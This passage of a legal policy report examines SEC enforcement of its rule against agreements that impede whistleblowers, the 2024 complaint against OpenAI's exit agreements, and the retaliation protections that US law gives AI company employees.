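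From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked certain clients to sign a confidential release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release let them answer the SEC's questions but not approach it first. Permission to answer questions gave clients little protection, because the SEC often doesn't know whom to question until someone comes forward. At least 362 clients signed, for amounts between about $1,000 and $165,000. The SEC (2024) fined the firm $18 million. In some cases the firm itself had reported the dispute to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but the SEC decided that this did not mitigate the restriction on clients.

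The replacement wording that companies adopted after these cases gives a good idea of what the SEC considers adequate. Under the clause that Brink's agreed to use, employees can contact any government agency and give it documents without notifying the company or getting its approval. They can keep any award, and they owe the company no damages for the confidential information they hand over. An employee can understand this clause without knowing her rights under securities law.

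### Clauses that nobody invoked

The SEC penalised KBR, Guggenheim and Foot Locker even though it acknowledged in each case that it knew of nobody whom the clause had kept from talking to its staff, and of no attempt by the company to enforce the clause. The rule forbids any action to impede a report, and the SEC reads this as applying whether or not the action succeeds. This reading also has a practical reason, since the SEC would rarely hear from someone who had stayed silent because of a contract.

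Soon after the KBR order, the law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* argued that an "action to impede" is one taken for the purpose of impeding. The SEC had not found that KBR intended to stop anyone from reporting, and had looked only at the effect of the wording. This objection is serious in KBR's case, because the company wrote its form before the rule existed and the stated aim was to protect the integrity of its own investigations. It is much weaker for Brink's, whose lawyers knew about the rule when they added the damages clause.

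The SEC found that Guggenheim and J.P. Morgan Securities had broken the rule "willfully", but it used the word in a limited legal sense. A firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it does not know that this breaks a rule. A company that copies an old template without reading the rule could meet that standard.

### Settlements and a court judgment

All seven of these cases settled, with the companies agreeing to the orders without admitting the SEC's findings. Each order applies only to the company that signed it. The orders are good evidence of how the SEC interprets its rule, but a judge would not have to agree with that interpretation.

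One judge has ruled on the scope of the rule, in a case against Collector's Coffee, a start-up that planned an online marketplace for collectibles, and its founder, Mykalai Kontilai. The company raised nearly $30 million from about 200 investors. When some of them complained in 2015, the company bought back their shares for $50,015, and they promised not to contact government agencies to prompt an investigation. In 2017 it settled a lawsuit by two other investors by agreeing to return the $1.5 million they had invested, and they promised not to initiate any communication with regulators, including the SEC.

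When SEC staff approached the two investors, their lawyer replied that a confidentiality agreement prevented them from speaking voluntarily, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*. They cooperated only after the SEC served them with subpoenas, which the agreement allowed them to answer. Collector's Coffee and Kontilai then sued the investors for breach of contract and told other investors about the lawsuit.

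The defendants argued that the SEC had exceeded its powers, because the rule applies to any "person" while the part of Dodd-Frank it is based on protects only employees who blow the whistle. Judge Victor Marrero, of the federal district court in Manhattan, rejected this argument in July 2021, in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee Inc., et al*. According to the National Law Review, he relied on the act's definition of a whistleblower, which refers to "any individual". He also rejected an argument that the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That November, in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, he held both defendants liable.

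The decision supports the SEC's view of who is bound and who is protected. It offers less support on clauses that nobody has invoked, because Collector's Coffee had actually sued people for talking to the SEC. Marrero counted both the agreements and the lawsuit as actions to impede, but did not have to decide whether the agreements alone would have been enough. The agreements also banned contact with the SEC outright, so the case did not test a waiver of whistleblower awards. Other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on these questions.

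Some lawyers still think the rule goes too far. In *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, Bishop calls it "outrageously broad" because, as written, it applies to anyone who does anything to impede a whistleblower. To test that objection, a company would have to turn down a settlement and fight the SEC in court, which would usually cost more than the penalty.

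An employee probably can't sue under the rule herself. According to a law firm's post on LexBlog, it creates no private right of action, so only the SEC can enforce it, though no court seems to have ruled on the point. An employee punished for reporting may be able to sue under separate laws against retaliation. If a company sued her for breaking a confidentiality clause, she could argue in her defence that the clause was void insofar as it restricted reports to the SEC. But an employee who has only signed an unlawful clause, and wants a court to strike it out, would have to persuade the SEC to act.

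### What a violation costs

The penalties vary widely, both in total and per signer. The last column below shows what an AI company with 500 signed agreements would pay at each company's rate per signer.

| Company | Year | People who signed | Penalty | Penalty per person | Cost of 500 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Not stated | $130,000 | – | – |
| BlueLinx | 2016 | About 160 | $265,000 | About $1,660 | About $830,000 |
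| Guggenheim Securities | 2021 | Not stated | $208,912 | – | – |
| Brink's | 2022 | About 8,000 to 12,000 | $400,000 | About $33 to $50 | About $17,000 to $25,000 |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 | About $5.1 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | At least 362 | $18 million | About $49,700 | About $24.9 million |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | About 148 | $148,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 |

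At Foot Locker's rate, 500 unlawful agreements would cost an AI company $500,000. That is less than a third of the equity Kokotajlo alone expected to lose, and less than a twentieth of the $11 million the average seller received in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale. A company that cared only about money could easily decide the silence was worth paying for, especially since the SEC might never find out. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert Q&A SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies* counted 21 enforcement actions over such agreements and practices by December 2023, more than 12 years after the rule took effect.

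At J.P. Morgan's rate, the same agreements would bring a penalty of nearly $25 million, which a company would notice. The SEC has not published a set penalty per agreement, and its penalties also depend on the company's size, what the clause restricted and how quickly the company fixed it. In September 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The SEC Whistleblower Program and Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*. The firm had restricted what new employees could disclose and gotten about 400 departing employees to affirm that they had filed no complaints. The investment adviser GQG Partners paid $500,000 the next year, according to London (2024), *The SEC is Serious about the Whistleblower Protection Rule. Don't Blow It!*.

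Courts can impose larger penalties on small companies than most of these settlements did. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee, Inc* (Marrero, 2025), the judge ordered the company to pay $1,552,316 and Kontilai to pay $310,462 for breaking the rule. Both had also committed fraud and tried to enforce the agreements, so a company that never enforced the clause in its exit papers could expect to pay less.

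Low penalties also weaken the incentive to report the clauses. A whistleblower earns an award only if the sanctions exceed $1 million, and of the seven settlements in the table, only J.P. Morgan's did. Someone who gave the SEC a copy of Foot Locker's agreement would have received nothing unless the tip also exposed violations that brought the sanctions above $1 million. The penalties go to the government, not to the people who signed the agreements.

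### Enforcement since January 2025

Foot Locker's settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The SEC had been much more active before this gap of about 16 months. Sullivan & Cromwell counted five actions in 2023, and in 2024 the SEC settled cases against J.P. Morgan Securities and GQG, as well as seven others at once.

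Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) reports that departures cut the SEC's total staff by about 15% between October 2024 and May 2025. For the 2026 fiscal year, the agency requested funding for 1,178 full-time positions in its enforcement division, compared with 1,424 in 2024. Economists at the Brattle Group counted 506 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, 13% fewer than the year before. Atkins, who took office in April 2025, has argued that rewarding staff for the number of cases they bring encourages them to stretch the law.

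Gibson Dunn expected the smaller SEC to concentrate on "cases of genuine harm and bad acts", but Foot Locker's case does not fit that description very well. Pillsbury points out that the SEC brought the case without any apparent fraud or harm to investors, even though the company had cooperated and corrected its agreements. Foot Locker had begun to phase out its waiver of whistleblower awards in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but it missed some templates and kept using those until June. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) warns that the simple facts and modest penalty make the case easy to underestimate. The SEC evidently still considers an award waiver unlawful, even one that a company never enforced and had mostly abandoned.

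Penalties for breaking the rule have fallen, though. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes Foot Locker's penalty as a significant decrease from many earlier ones. Foot Locker began fixing the problem early, which may explain part of the difference. But Monolith, whose only violation was also an award waiver, received credit for fixing the problem too, and it paid about ten times as much per agreement. The comparison with older cases is less clear, since Brink's paid far less per person in 2022 than Foot Locker did. Foot Locker's total penalty was close to KBR's in 2015, and lower after inflation.

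In May 2026 the SEC also dropped a policy, more than 50 years old, that barred companies from publicly denying its allegations after they settled. A company can now pay the penalty and tell its staff that it did nothing wrong.

The SEC did not order Foot Locker to contact the 148 people who had signed its agreements, although KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's had each agreed to contact the people who signed theirs. Unless Foot Locker did so voluntarily, some of the 148 may still believe that they gave up their right to a whistleblower award.

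## The 2024 whistleblower complaint against OpenAI

By July 2024, at least one current or former OpenAI employee had asked the SEC to enforce Rule 21F-17(a) against the company. Stephen Kohn of Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that represents whistleblowers, handled the case. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) credits the firm with the first successful SEC case over restrictive NDAs, in 2015, the year of the KBR order.

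### A secret complaint and a leaked letter

The firm first sent the SEC a formal complaint with copies of OpenAI's agreements attached. Kohn wrote that the complaint sought a full investigation of the NDAs and of any "underlying issues or misconduct" that they might have deterred employees from disclosing. On 1 July he followed it with a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, in which he pressed for an immediate investigation of the agreements.

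The letter was marked strictly confidential, but the Washington Post reported on it on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) attributed the leak to an unnamed congressional source. The firm also published a redacted copy of the letter.

The complaint, its exhibits and the identity of anyone behind it remain confidential. Kohn said only that he acted for "one or more" people, so the plural "whistleblowers" in most accounts may be wrong. SEC rules let a person report anonymously and still qualify for an award, but only through a lawyer.

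This secrecy makes Kohn's claims hard to check. The closest public documents are the exit papers that Vox posted, but Kohn told the SEC that employees had signed restrictive contracts to get jobs as well as severance payments.

### The alleged violations

Kohn listed four violations and cited earlier SEC orders for each. The last column of the table gives the closest term in the General Release, the exit agreement that Vox posted. This agreement may or may not be among the complaint's exhibits.

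| Alleged violation | SEC orders Kohn cited | Closest term in the General Release |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses that did not exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC | Brink's | Clause 14, the promise not to disparage OpenAI to any third party |
| A requirement to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities | KBR, BlueLinx, Guggenheim, Brink's | Clause 12, which required the chief operating officer's written consent |
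| Secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law | J.P. Morgan Securities | Clause 10, which kept the terms confidential "now and forever" |
| A waiver of payments meant to encourage whistleblowers | BlueLinx and four other companies | Clause 5, which gave up money that an agency might recover for the employee |

The allegation about secrecy depends on the others. If an agreement unlawfully discourages reports to the SEC, it is itself evidence of a violation, and a promise to keep its terms secret stops the employee from showing that evidence to the SEC. Clause 10 let her share the terms with only a few people, and regulators were not among them.

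Kohn also asked the SEC to check whether OpenAI had broken a federal law that makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. He did not include this among the four violations. A restrictive contract alone probably would not break this law unless the company also harmed someone for making a report.

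### The remedies Kohn requested

According to a summary by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, and to make the company tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC. They also wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for all the improper agreements and direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" those agreements had created.

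The inspection could have been the most useful of these. It would have shown whether the hiring contracts, which nobody has published, had the same faults as the exit papers. It could also have covered contracts with investors, whom the rule protects too.

The notice to employees resembles what KBR agreed to in 2015. OpenAI's May 2024 memo was not a substitute, because its published parts did not tell former employees that they had a right to contact the SEC or to collect an award. The request about culture is harder to turn into an order. The SEC can require new wording and check that the company uses it, but it has no obvious way to measure whether staff feel free to speak.

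### The legal argument

Kohn's case against OpenAI comes down to four premises:

1. Rule 21F-17(a) applied to OpenAI even though it was a private company.
2. OpenAI's agreements impeded people from contacting the SEC.
3. No carve-out in the agreements removed the obstacle.
4. OpenAI's later repairs did not undo the violation.

If all four are true, OpenAI broke the rule, even if it never enforced the agreements against anyone.

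### Whether the rule reached a private company

OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that Congress designed the whistleblower programme for the stock market and that, because OpenAI had no public shareholders in 2024, its exit papers were a matter for employment law. Kohn's letter gives this argument a little support, because it quotes a Senate report on the "corporate code of silence" that was particularly concerned with investors in publicly traded companies.

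The rule's wording supports applying it to private companies such as OpenAI, since it covers any "person", and the SEC had penalised Monolith, another private company, the year before. Kohn's firm took the same position in a fact sheet on AI companies' NDAs. According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), the rules it cited apply to companies ranging from those on the New York Stock Exchange to privately held LLCs. The holding company for OpenAI's staff equity was an LLC.

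OpenAI's history also shows why the rule matters at a private company. The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, according to Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The agency was examining Sam Altman's internal communications in connection with his brief removal as chief executive that November. An employee who left OpenAI in early 2024 could easily have known something the SEC wanted to find out, which makes this the most secure of Kohn's premises.

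### Whether the agreements impeded reports to the SEC

One objection to the complaint is that the people who signed were worried about safety, not securities fraud. Kohn's own case was largely about safety. His statement quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the dangers of advanced AI, and his letter relied on a 2023 executive order about AI risks, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The SEC does not regulate AI safety, so a contract that stopped an employee from warning the public about a dangerous model did not keep any securities violation from the SEC.

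But a blanket ban also covers securities reports. A promise not to disparage OpenAI to any third party applies to both an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe and an accountant who thinks the company has exaggerated its revenue. The rule is about what a contract restricts, so it doesn't matter which of them OpenAI had in mind or which one signed.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Rushed testing would matter to the SEC only if OpenAI had misled investors about it, and neither the public letter nor the reporting on the letter shows that OpenAI did.

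The reply does have a drawback for Kohn's side, because even a complete victory at the SEC would not have freed a safety researcher to warn the public about a model that OpenAI had described honestly to its investors.

The agreements could have violated the SEC's rule even though they did not stop someone who worked at OpenAI, or had recently left, from sending them to the SEC. As the SEC reads the rule, an action to impede a report need not succeed to be a violation. That person also found a specialist lawyer and stayed anonymous, so their report is weak evidence of how everyone else read the contract.

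### Whether a carve-out saved the agreements

OpenAI's best defence is probably the exception for government agencies in clause 5 of the General Release. If the complaint's exhibits contained the same clause, OpenAI could have argued that its non-disparagement and consent terms never applied to the SEC.

One reply is that the exception was hard to use. An employee had seven days to work out how it fitted with clauses 12 and 14, and could lose her equity if she got this wrong. Still, the exception was in the same document as the restrictions, which puts OpenAI in a better position than Guggenheim, whose manual told staff to follow the stricter of two policies. A judge might well accept OpenAI's exception as adequate.

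The stronger reply is that clause 5 also contained the waiver of money recovered by an agency. OpenAI could argue that the waiver does not cover SEC awards, because the SEC pays them from a government fund rather than recovering them for anyone. But the same argument applied to Monolith's agreement, which referred to recovering "money damages", and the SEC penalised Monolith anyway.

The later Foot Locker order supports Kohn on this point. The SEC found that Foot Locker's award waiver had "raised impediments to participation in the Commission’s whistleblower program". But the rule forbids impeding communication with the agency's staff, which is not quite the same as participation in an award programme. A company willing to fight in court could use that difference in its defence.

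Some people think the SEC's approach invites abuse. In *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs* (2024), the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine jokes that the easiest lucrative job in finance might be to join a hedge fund, sign its standard confidentiality agreement and send it to the SEC, which would fine the fund $10 million and pay the new employee $3 million. The figures are realistic, since they match D. E. Shaw's actual fine and the highest award the law allows for a fine of that size.

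Levine's joke works less well for OpenAI. At J.P. Morgan's penalty per person, 21 unlawful agreements would bring OpenAI's penalty past the $1 million threshold for an award, but at Foot Locker's rate it would take more than 1,000. The whistleblower could have taken the risk and received nothing. Even if money was the motive, the SEC could read the agreements and decide whether they were lawful.

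For the published General Release, the allegation about the waiver of awards is the most likely to succeed, and the allegation about a consent requirement is weaker than Kohn implies in his summary. That assessment could change if the hiring contracts required OpenAI's consent and made no exception for regulators, because they would then have the same fault as KBR's form.

### Whether the repairs came too late

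OpenAI had started to fix its agreements before Kohn wrote to Gensler. Kohn acknowledged this in his letter by referring to the company's "prior NDAs" and asking the SEC to review the changes. OpenAI could reasonably have asked what a penalty would achieve. Under the SEC's enforcement manual, staff may recommend a lower penalty, or none, for a company that polices itself, reports its own violations, repairs the damage and cooperates.

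In response, Kohn cited the KBR case, in which the SEC imposed a fine even though the company had agreed to correct its form. Foot Locker is an even closer comparison because it had begun making corrections before SEC staff approached it. Correcting an unlawful agreement limits how many people sign it, but does not change what earlier employees signed.

The premise holds on the question of whether OpenAI broke the rule, but much less clearly on how much it should have paid. OpenAI could claim credit for acting in May, before the complaint became public, but it acted only after Vox had exposed the agreements.

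### OpenAI's answers

ABC News reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the letter. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a Washington Post article, quotes three of the public answers the company gave over the following weeks.

In July, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company had changed its departure process "to remove nondisparagement terms", which addressed one of Kohn's four allegations. On 1 August, Bourgeois said OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local government agency. Altman wrote on X the same day that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used.

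A whistleblower policy helps, but an employee whose contract contains a specific restriction may still wonder which takes precedence. None of the three statements mentioned the waivers of whistleblower awards or the secrecy of the agreements, although Bourgeois said OpenAI had updated its documents.

The company was also inconsistent about whom it had released. Bourgeois said OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". A day earlier, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told five senators that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements except where they were mutual, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Both statements can be accurate only if OpenAI had no mutual agreements left, in which case Kwon had no reason to mention them.

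The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as keeping them out of tender offers. Kwon wrote that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but did not answer the question about tender offers.

### Grassley's three questions

Senator Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, giving him two weeks, until 15 August, to answer three questions:

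- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, Grassley wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? For each one, he asked which authority and what information it concerned, and whether OpenAI had given permission.
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

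Copies of the new agreements would have let outsiders check OpenAI's assurances against the actual wording. The question about requests was a way to test Kohn's claim that employees needed consent, since a company that enforced such a requirement would normally have records of people asking. But an answer of zero could have meant that nobody wanted to report anything, that people reported without asking, or that they were afraid to ask.

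When the letter went out, OpenAI had not provided the documents that Grassley's staff had already requested, his spokesperson Clare Slattery told the Post. No reply to the three questions appears to be public, though OpenAI may have answered privately, as companies often do with congressional requests. Grassley could not easily force OpenAI to answer. As the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, which Democrats then controlled, he could not issue a subpoena on his own.

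### No public outcome at the SEC

As of early December 2026, 29 months after Kohn's letter, there is no public record of an SEC action against OpenAI over its agreements, a letter closing an investigation, or a disclosure by OpenAI of any investigation. It is not publicly known whether the SEC opened one in response to the complaint. The reported subpoena of December 2023 came at least six months before the letter and concerned what OpenAI had told investors, so it is not evidence that the SEC took up the complaint.

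The SEC's silence would be expected in most circumstances, because nearly everything before a formal charge happens in private. Under the SEC's manual, staff who have preliminarily decided to recommend charges normally send the company a Wells notice setting out the alleged violations. The company typically has four weeks to respond. Staff then send a memo to the commissioners, who must authorise any enforcement action and often vote on it in a closed meeting. OpenAI could have gone through almost all of this without any public announcement.

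The SEC has further reason to say nothing in a whistleblower case. BKLW's *SEC Enforcement Manual 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that staff may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity. If only a few people had left a company with a particular version of the exit papers, even confirming which agreements the SEC had received might narrow down who the whistleblower was.

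The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could still act until 2029 on agreements that people signed in the spring of 2024. BKLW puts the limit for injunctions at ten years. These investigations can be slow. Brink's knew by early 2018 that the SEC was investigating it and did not settle until June 2022.

If the SEC has closed the matter, the public might never hear of it, because the agency does not routinely publish the termination letters that tell a company its case is over. Davis Polk's *SEC Updates Its Enforcement Manual* (2026) reports that the February 2026 revision added guidance on these letters and on closing investigations. The SEC has long maintained that the letters do not exonerate the recipient. The agency might drop a case because the agreements were lawful, because OpenAI had already fixed them, or because a smaller enforcement staff had more urgent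 work.

A change in SEC policy after Gensler left in January 2025 is a less convincing explanation. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes the Foot Locker settlement as a sign that the policy has continued.

The SEC's long silence makes a penalty somewhat less likely than it seemed in 2024, since the agency has had plenty of time to bring what Kohn considered a simple case. But the silence is little evidence of whether the agreements were lawful, because neither a decision not to sue nor an ongoing investigation is a ruling on that question.

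OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may produce more information. A public prospectus must describe material legal proceedings, including any that the company knows a government agency is contemplating, but OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune in September that the company would not rush to go public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

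Even the prospectus might not mention the complaint. At J.P. Morgan's rate, the penalty for 500 agreements would be roughly $25 million, or 0.002% of that valuation. OpenAI could reasonably decide that this amount was too small to matter to investors.

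## Which warnings existing US law protects

The laws that limit restrictive contracts are mostly separate from the laws that protect employees from punishment, and an employee can have one protection without the other. An SEC penalty against OpenAI would have confirmed that the company could not use a contract to block reports to the agency, but it would not have protected an employee whom OpenAI fired for making such a report. Most Americans work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, so an employee whose contract lets her speak to anyone can still lose her job for doing so. Even an employee with strong protection against dismissal may be sued over the trade secrets in her report.

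Retaliation is dismissal or other harm done to someone for making a protected disclosure. Whether the law protects a disclosure depends on its subject, its recipient and whether the person making it reasonably believes it. For example, federal law protects an accountant at a listed company who emails her manager that the company has invented sales. This protection doesn't apply if she complains to him that a new product is a mistake, because the subject isn't covered, or if she sends the evidence of invented sales to a newspaper, because the recipient isn't covered. She doesn't have to be right about the fraud, but she has to believe it happened, and her belief has to be reasonable for someone with her training and knowledge of the facts.

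No single federal law protects everyone who reports a danger at a private company. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* lists separate laws, each of which covers particular workers and has its own process for seeking relief. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees.

### Dodd-Frank and reports to the SEC

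The Dodd-Frank Act forbids employers to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower for giving information to the SEC. It applies to any "employer", so it covered OpenAI and Anthropic when both were private. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", and in *Digital Realty v. Somers* the Supreme Court held that it therefore does not protect an employee who has not reported to the SEC.

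Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls in violation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He alleged that the company fired him for it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind*, Somers never reported the alleged violation to the SEC. He also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint and sued under Dodd-Frank seven months after the alleged retaliation.

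In February 2018 all nine justices ruled against Somers. He and the federal government had argued that this reading would remove protection from auditors and lawyers, who often have to report problems internally. The Court answered that they keep it if they also report to the SEC before the employer retaliates.

The ruling leaves employees exposed when they raise a problem internally first, as most companies ask them to. The National Law Review's *Dodd-Frank SEC Whistleblower Protection Post Digital Realty* reports that about 85% of SEC award recipients had done so, and argues that the decision will discourage reporting. But the decision could also give an employee with a good lawyer reason to write to the SEC before she tells her manager, which would leave the company less chance to fix the problem itself.

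### Sarbanes-Oxley and internal reports

Sarbanes-Oxley does protect reports to a manager, but it covers fewer employers than Dodd-Frank and gives employees much less time to bring a claim. The table compares the two laws as they appear in the U.S. Code.

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Any employer | Companies with registered securities or a duty to file public reports, their consolidated subsidiaries, and their contractors |
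| Whom the employee must tell | The SEC | A federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| Subject of the report | Violations of securities law | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders |
| Time limit | Six years, or three from learning the facts, and never more than ten | 180 days from the retaliation or from learning of it |
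| Where the claim starts | Federal court | The Labor Department, with a right to go to court if it has not decided within 180 days |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Single, with interest |
| Forced arbitration | No express ban | Banned |

An engineer with a $300,000 salary who won a retaliation case after two years out of work could receive $600,000 in back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley or $1.2 million under Dodd-Frank, before interest and any deduction for other earnings. Neither law mentions equity, but Sarbanes-Oxley provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which could include equity that would have vested if she had stayed.

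Both laws forbid discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment". If a company excluded a former employee from a tender offer because she had reported it to the SEC, it could argue that neither law applied, since she no longer worked there. She could reasonably reply that she earned the equity through her job, but the wording does not settle the question.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to the employees of a public company's private contractors. The case concerned mutual funds, which sell shares to the public but usually have no employees of their own. Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) explains that a law covering only public companies' own employees would have left out the whole mutual fund industry. The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*.

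*Lawson* could help someone at an outside firm that tests models for a publicly traded AI company. If her employer fired her for reporting that the AI company was deceiving its shareholders, she could sue. But some lower courts have read the decision narrowly, so her claim would be stronger if the fraud concerned the work her firm was hired to do.

An employee also has to prove why she lost her job, and companies rarely admit to retaliation. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the securities firm UBS, had to certify that his reports to customers reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, later recommended removing him, and UBS fired him.

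A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that he must prove retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to prove it. Under the test described in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

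This test would be useful in disputes at AI companies, but many fall outside Sarbanes-Oxley. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the law had applied, and she had shown that her objections contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence for its explanation. But OpenAI had no listed shares, and an objection to a risky product is not by itself a report of fraud.

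### What a share listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley covers a company once it has registered a class of securities under the Securities Exchange Act, which it must do to list on a stock exchange. Anthropic became covered when it listed in November 2026. If it had fired an engineer that September for telling her manager that the company was misleading investors, she would probably have had no claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but she would have one if it fired her for the same report in December.

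OpenAI's confidential draft filing does not register any securities, so for now an OpenAI employee who suspects securities fraud generally has to contact the SEC to get federal protection against retaliation.

Google DeepMind's position is different because its parent, Alphabet, is already publicly traded, and Sarbanes-Oxley expressly covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's accounts. But federal appeals courts have refused to apply the law to people who work abroad, which probably excludes most of the staff at DeepMind's London headquarters, who have to rely on British law.

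A listing also gives employees more company statements to compare with what they see at work, because a public company must publish regular reports on its business and main risks. The company must also let employees complain confidentially and anonymously to its board's audit committee. The law requires that channel only for accounting and auditing matters, so a listed company does not have to give its safety researchers a similar route to the board.

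### When a safety claim is also a securities matter

A false statement about safety can be securities fraud even if selling the product is legal. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its 737 MAX airliner after a fatal crash. The SEC alleged that Boeing assured the public the aircraft was safe while knowing that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem.

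The same reasoning could apply to an AI company. Suppose the company states in its prospectus that before releasing any model, it tests whether the model can escape from a secure environment. Managers then skip the test on one model to meet a launch date, and the company keeps selling shares without correcting the prospectus. An engineer who knows this can report a suspected securities violation, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

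To be unlawful, the statement must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An escape could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, so a skipped test might well be material. The company would also have to be at fault, which under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule means that it intended to deceive or was reckless. An engineer who makes the report needs only a reasonable belief that the statement was unlawful, so she doesn't have to prove what the executives were thinking.

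Much of what AI companies publish about safety is too vague to support a claim of securities fraud. Courts usually treat a sentence such as "safety is central to our mission" as puffery, a boast that no reasonable investor would rely on. A stated plan to test future models is false only if the company did not intend to follow it when it made the statement. A company that says nothing about its tests is even harder to accuse, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the relevant part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

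General securities law gives the least help to staff at the companies that disclose the least. Employees can report a company that skips steps in a safety process it has published, but if the company never promised any tests, skipping them gives employees no securities violation to report.

Wire fraud, one of the offences that Sarbanes-Oxley lists, means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property from investors, customers or anyone else through false statements. If a listed company sold a model to hospitals by lying about its safety tests, an employee could argue that Sarbanes-Oxley protected a report about the lie.

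### Criminal retaliation and trade secrets

The criminal ban on retaliation that Kohn cited in his letter to the SEC covers more subjects, since the offence an employee reports need not involve securities. The ban, set out in the U.S. Code's *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*, applies to private companies and individual managers. It forbids harming someone because they informed a law enforcement officer, including by interfering with their job or livelihood.

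The criminal law is much harder to use than the civil laws. An employee can't start a criminal case herself, and prosecutors would have to prove an intent to retaliate, which Murray did not have to prove. Her information also has to be truthful, so a reasonable mistake may not be enough. The officer she tells has to be a federal official, or someone working for or advising the federal government, with authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. The law can therefore cover a report to an FBI agent, but not one to a journalist.

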